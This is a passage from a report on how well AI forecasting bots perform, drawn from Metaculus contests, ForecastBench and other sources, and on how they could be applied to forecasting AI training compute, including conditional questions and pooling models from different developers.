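Pooling a few good bots helped more than pooling all of them. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for a team of the top ten. Metaculus pools forecasts on yes-or-no questions by taking the median, which is less accurate when most of the bots are weak.

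After the spring contest, Metaculus also surveyed the bots' builders and correlated their methods with the scores of about 42 bots.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 |
| Capped very high and low probabilities | −0.03 |
| Combined different models | −0.10 |
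| Averaged several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Extremized its forecasts | −0.30 |

None of these results is statistically significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. They also don't show what caused a bot's score, since builders who average forecasts may differ in many other ways from those who don't. Still, the result for extremizing conflicts with the AIA Forecaster's large gain from Platt scaling. Newer models' forecasts may be less hedged than o3's, in which case a power of √3 would make them overconfident. Developers should therefore retest extremizing whenever they change models.

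The choice of search tool seemed to matter little. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools, and their scores were so close that the differences could be due to chance.

Bots did relatively well on questions about amounts. In the spring, they beat the Pros by 3.5 points on 21 such questions but lost by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions. This is encouraging for forecasts of FLOP, but 21 questions is a very small sample. A typical one was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a figure the company soon publishes, unlike most companies' training compute.

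### Forecasts of training runs, data centres and chips

The results from FutureEval, the September cup and ForecastBench don't show how accurate AI systems are at forecasting compute. FutureEval includes questions on AI and computing, but Metaculus reports scores by question format, not by subject. The September cup asked whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development, but the Hindustan Times gives only overall placings. ForecastBench takes some questions from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so it could include the one about a 10^27 FLOP run, but that question may not resolve until mid-2027.

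Most of the available examples have not been scored. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the chance of a US-China treaty that slows AI and checks compliance by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. In another example, the Manifold bot misjudged DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

Most compute questions also lack a reliable market price for an AI to use. Dominus reports that the basic models ForecastBench runs itself scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Systems with good search tools, such as the AIA Forecaster, do much better than these models without a price, but their scores on well-known markets probably overstate their accuracy on obscure questions about compute.

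According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. This summer they gave a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes. AI has since solved one. Forecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting a little, but this approach may fail when a technology improves quickly.

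Some bots have this habit written into their instructions. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots says that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". For training compute, the status quo could mean either that the record stays where it is or that it keeps growing fivefold a year. A better prompt for compute would include the trend line and require the model to justify any departure from it.

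AI's main advantage in forecasting compute may be that it can do tedious research quickly and at low cost. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. AI could research building permits, grid connections and chip orders just as thoroughly. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI could therefore update a forecast for every large data centre each day, which no human panel would do.

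### Forecasts over several years

The evidence for AI forecasters covers short periods. The cup runs for four months, and most of the forecasts in the AIA Forecaster's tests on busy markets were made between a day and three months before resolution. ForecastBench includes questions that run for decades, but only resolved questions affect the scores, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that these are mostly the shortest. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people are probably still better at forecasting years ahead, though nobody has tested this properly.

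Researchers can use old models to test longer forecasts without waiting. OpenAI gives o3's knowledge cutoff as May 2024, so researchers could ask o3 for the size of the largest training run at the end of 2025 and compare its answer with Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP. They would have to give it a fixed archive of documents instead of live search. The test would still produce few independent outcomes, because the same growth trend affects all of them.

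### Conditional questions

Planners often want to know what would happen under a particular policy, for example whether a Chinese company would train a model with 10^26 FLOP if the United States tightened its limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year ago, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is preparing a new test. Alur and colleagues left conditional questions to future work.

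Organisers can check some conditional forecasts for consistency immediately. Suppose a system forecasts a 40% chance of tighter export limits, and a 30% chance of the Chinese run with the new limits and 60% without them. The overall chance of the run must be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60%, or 48%. If the system's direct forecast of the run is 65%, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

Even an accurate answer may not show what the policy does. The United States might tighten its limits because Chinese companies were about to train much larger models. Large Chinese runs would then be more likely in cases with tighter limits, even if the limits held those companies back. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

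### Shared error and models from different developers

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. The AIA Forecaster's scores give a rough idea of how soon averaging stops helping with a single model. If σ² is the variance between runs, the mean of n runs has an expected Brier score of

B + σ²/n

where B is the score that the average would approach with endless runs. The scores of 0.1182 for one run and 0.1140 for ten imply that B is about 0.1135. Going from ten runs to a million would therefore improve the score by only 0.0005. What remains is unavoidable uncertainty about the outcomes and error that all the runs share.

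One option is to pool forecasts from different developers' models, which are trained differently and may make different mistakes. Suppose a forecast of the largest training run has three independent sources of error, measured in orders of magnitude. The public evidence is typically off by 0.3, each developer's model adds an error of 0.2, and each forecast drawn from a model adds another 0.2. Averaging ten forecasts from one model would give a typical error of 0.37. Averaging two forecasts from each of five developers' models would reduce it to 0.32, but adding more developers could not bring it below 0.30 because all the models share the error in the public evidence.

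Evidence that mixing models helps is limited. The Hindustan Times describes it as one of the techniques behind the best systems but says it is unclear whether such additions are decisive. The best open-source bot in spring's FutureEval came 11th overall, and it included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. But Metaculus found no clear link between using several models and scoring well among the bots in the spring survey.

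For compute, giving the systems different evidence may work better than changing only the model. Five different models given the same Epoch estimate will share its error. An organiser could have one system estimate the next training run's compute from data-centre power, another from chip deliveries and a third from company spending, and pool the results only after each had finished. Large gaps between the estimates would also show the organiser where to look for a mistake.
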